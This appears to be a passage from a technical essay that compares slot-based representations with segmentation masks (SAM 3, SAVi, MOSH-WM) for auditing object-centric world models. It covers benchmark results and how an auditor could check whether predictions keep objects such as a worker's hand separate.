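MOSH-WM, the predictor by Wang and colleagues described earlier, also calculates its position-like state Q from masks, without using the slot vectors. The masks come from a frozen SAVi model, so they have the usual slot errors. Each pixel is assigned entirely to the slot with the largest share of it.

To predict the next Q, the model combines a learned step D with the gradient of its energy function H with respect to the momentum-like state P:

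Q(t+1) = Q(t) + (1 − α) · D(t) + α · clip(∂H/∂P)

Here clip limits the size of the gradient, and α is 0.5. The network that computes D also receives a record of each object's appearance, so appearance can affect the prediction of the next Q even though it isn't used to measure the current one. An auditor could test for this by changing a glove's colour and checking whether the predicted path changes.

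On CLEVRER, which includes collisions and occlusions, MOSH-WM's perceptual error over ten predicted frames was 0.319, compared with 0.374 for SAVi-dyn and 0.381 for SlotFormer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mask model's errors carry over into the state. For example, if SAVi puts a hand and a mug in one mask, Q describes the motion of the pair.

Masks from SAM 3 might reduce such errors, since calculating Q requires only a region for each object. But the rest of MOSH-WM depends on SAVi's slots and decoder, so an engineer would have to replace those too. Wang and colleagues did not test an external segmenter.

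### The case for keeping slots

Rubinstein and colleagues themselves offer part of the slot researchers' defence. In synthetic scenes, researchers know every object's true position and colour, so they can check directly whether a representation keeps objects apart. Real photographs lack this information, so decoding the slots into masks became the usual substitute. Slot researchers also traditionally avoided labels because they assumed no ground truth would be available for object representations.

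Rubinstein and colleagues answer that labelled masks and text are now plentiful, so there is little reason to learn without them. That seems right for an audit. They also call the demand that each slot isolate one object overly restrictive for the field as a whole, but an auditor needs slots that do this.

Slot models have improved since the critique, especially with SemanticSlots. But SemanticSlots' mBO of 36.4 on MOVi-C is still about half of SAM's 73.5, although the test settings may differ.

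Slots can also help a segmenter on unfamiliar images. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrap Segmentation Foundation Model under Distribution Shift via Object-Centric Learning*, added slots to the original SAM. On CAMO, a set of photographs of camouflaged objects, overlap with the true masks rose from 62.7 to 74.9 when SAM received a box around each object. A competing adaptation without slots reached 73.4, so the slots may have added little there. The advantage was larger on medical images with rough outlines as prompts, at 79.6 compared with 67.4. For the bench, SAM's weakness on camouflaged objects matters more than the remedy, because a grey glove on a grey bench is partly camouflaged.

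The better argument for slots is that a slot-based world model predicts from them, and the planner uses those predictions. If the hand's slot is wrong, an auditor who reads it at least sees the same error that affects the plan. A segmenter running beside a scene-level model could outline every hand perfectly while the model's own latent omits them. Feeding the segmenter's output into the model, as OC-STORM does, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the model compresses each object vector before predicting.

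### Slots and masks against the four requirements

Segmenters come much closer than slots to giving each object one unit. As with CTRL-O, a prompt sets the level of detail. Software can also link a hand to a person when the hand's mask lies inside the person's, which a flat list of slots doesn't allow. To cover things nobody thought to name, such as the worker's loose hair, an auditor could add a segmenter such as HQES, which outlines everything without a prompt.

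Trackers also seem better than slots at keeping the same unit on the same object, but the MOSEv2 result is so low that a rule that depends on an object's history would still need further checks.

Attributes are easier to get from masks than from slots. The prompt supplies the class, and a mask combined with a depth camera gives a position in metres. The errors still need measuring, but an auditor can compare a mask directly with the picture. If the segmenter is frozen, retraining the world model doesn't change the masks, so the auditor doesn't have to check them again.

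With a segmentation model, however, the audit depends on a large network that nobody seems to have verified. SAM 3 was trained on 52 million masks in its high-quality image data and 1.4 billion synthetic ones, far too many for an auditor to review. Verifying its behaviour on all possible images of a hand would be at least as hard as verifying a slot encoder. Testing is more realistic, and everyone who uses the same frozen model could share the same tests.

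Segmentation helps least with the requirement that predictions keep objects separate, because there are no future frames to segment yet. OC-STORM has no term that ties a predicted vector to a particular real object. SCOUT's boxes stay separate by construction, but only for rigid objects in a scene where nothing else moves.

An engineer could decode the world model's predicted frames, run the segmenter on them, and compare the masks with those from the real frames once they arrive. If the segmenter finds a hand in the real frame but not in the predicted one, the model may have lost the hand, the decoder may have left out a small hand that the latent still represents, or the segmenter may have made a mistake. To see how often the decoder and segmenter lose a hand when no prediction is involved, the engineer could run the same comparison on decoded versions of frames the model has already observed.
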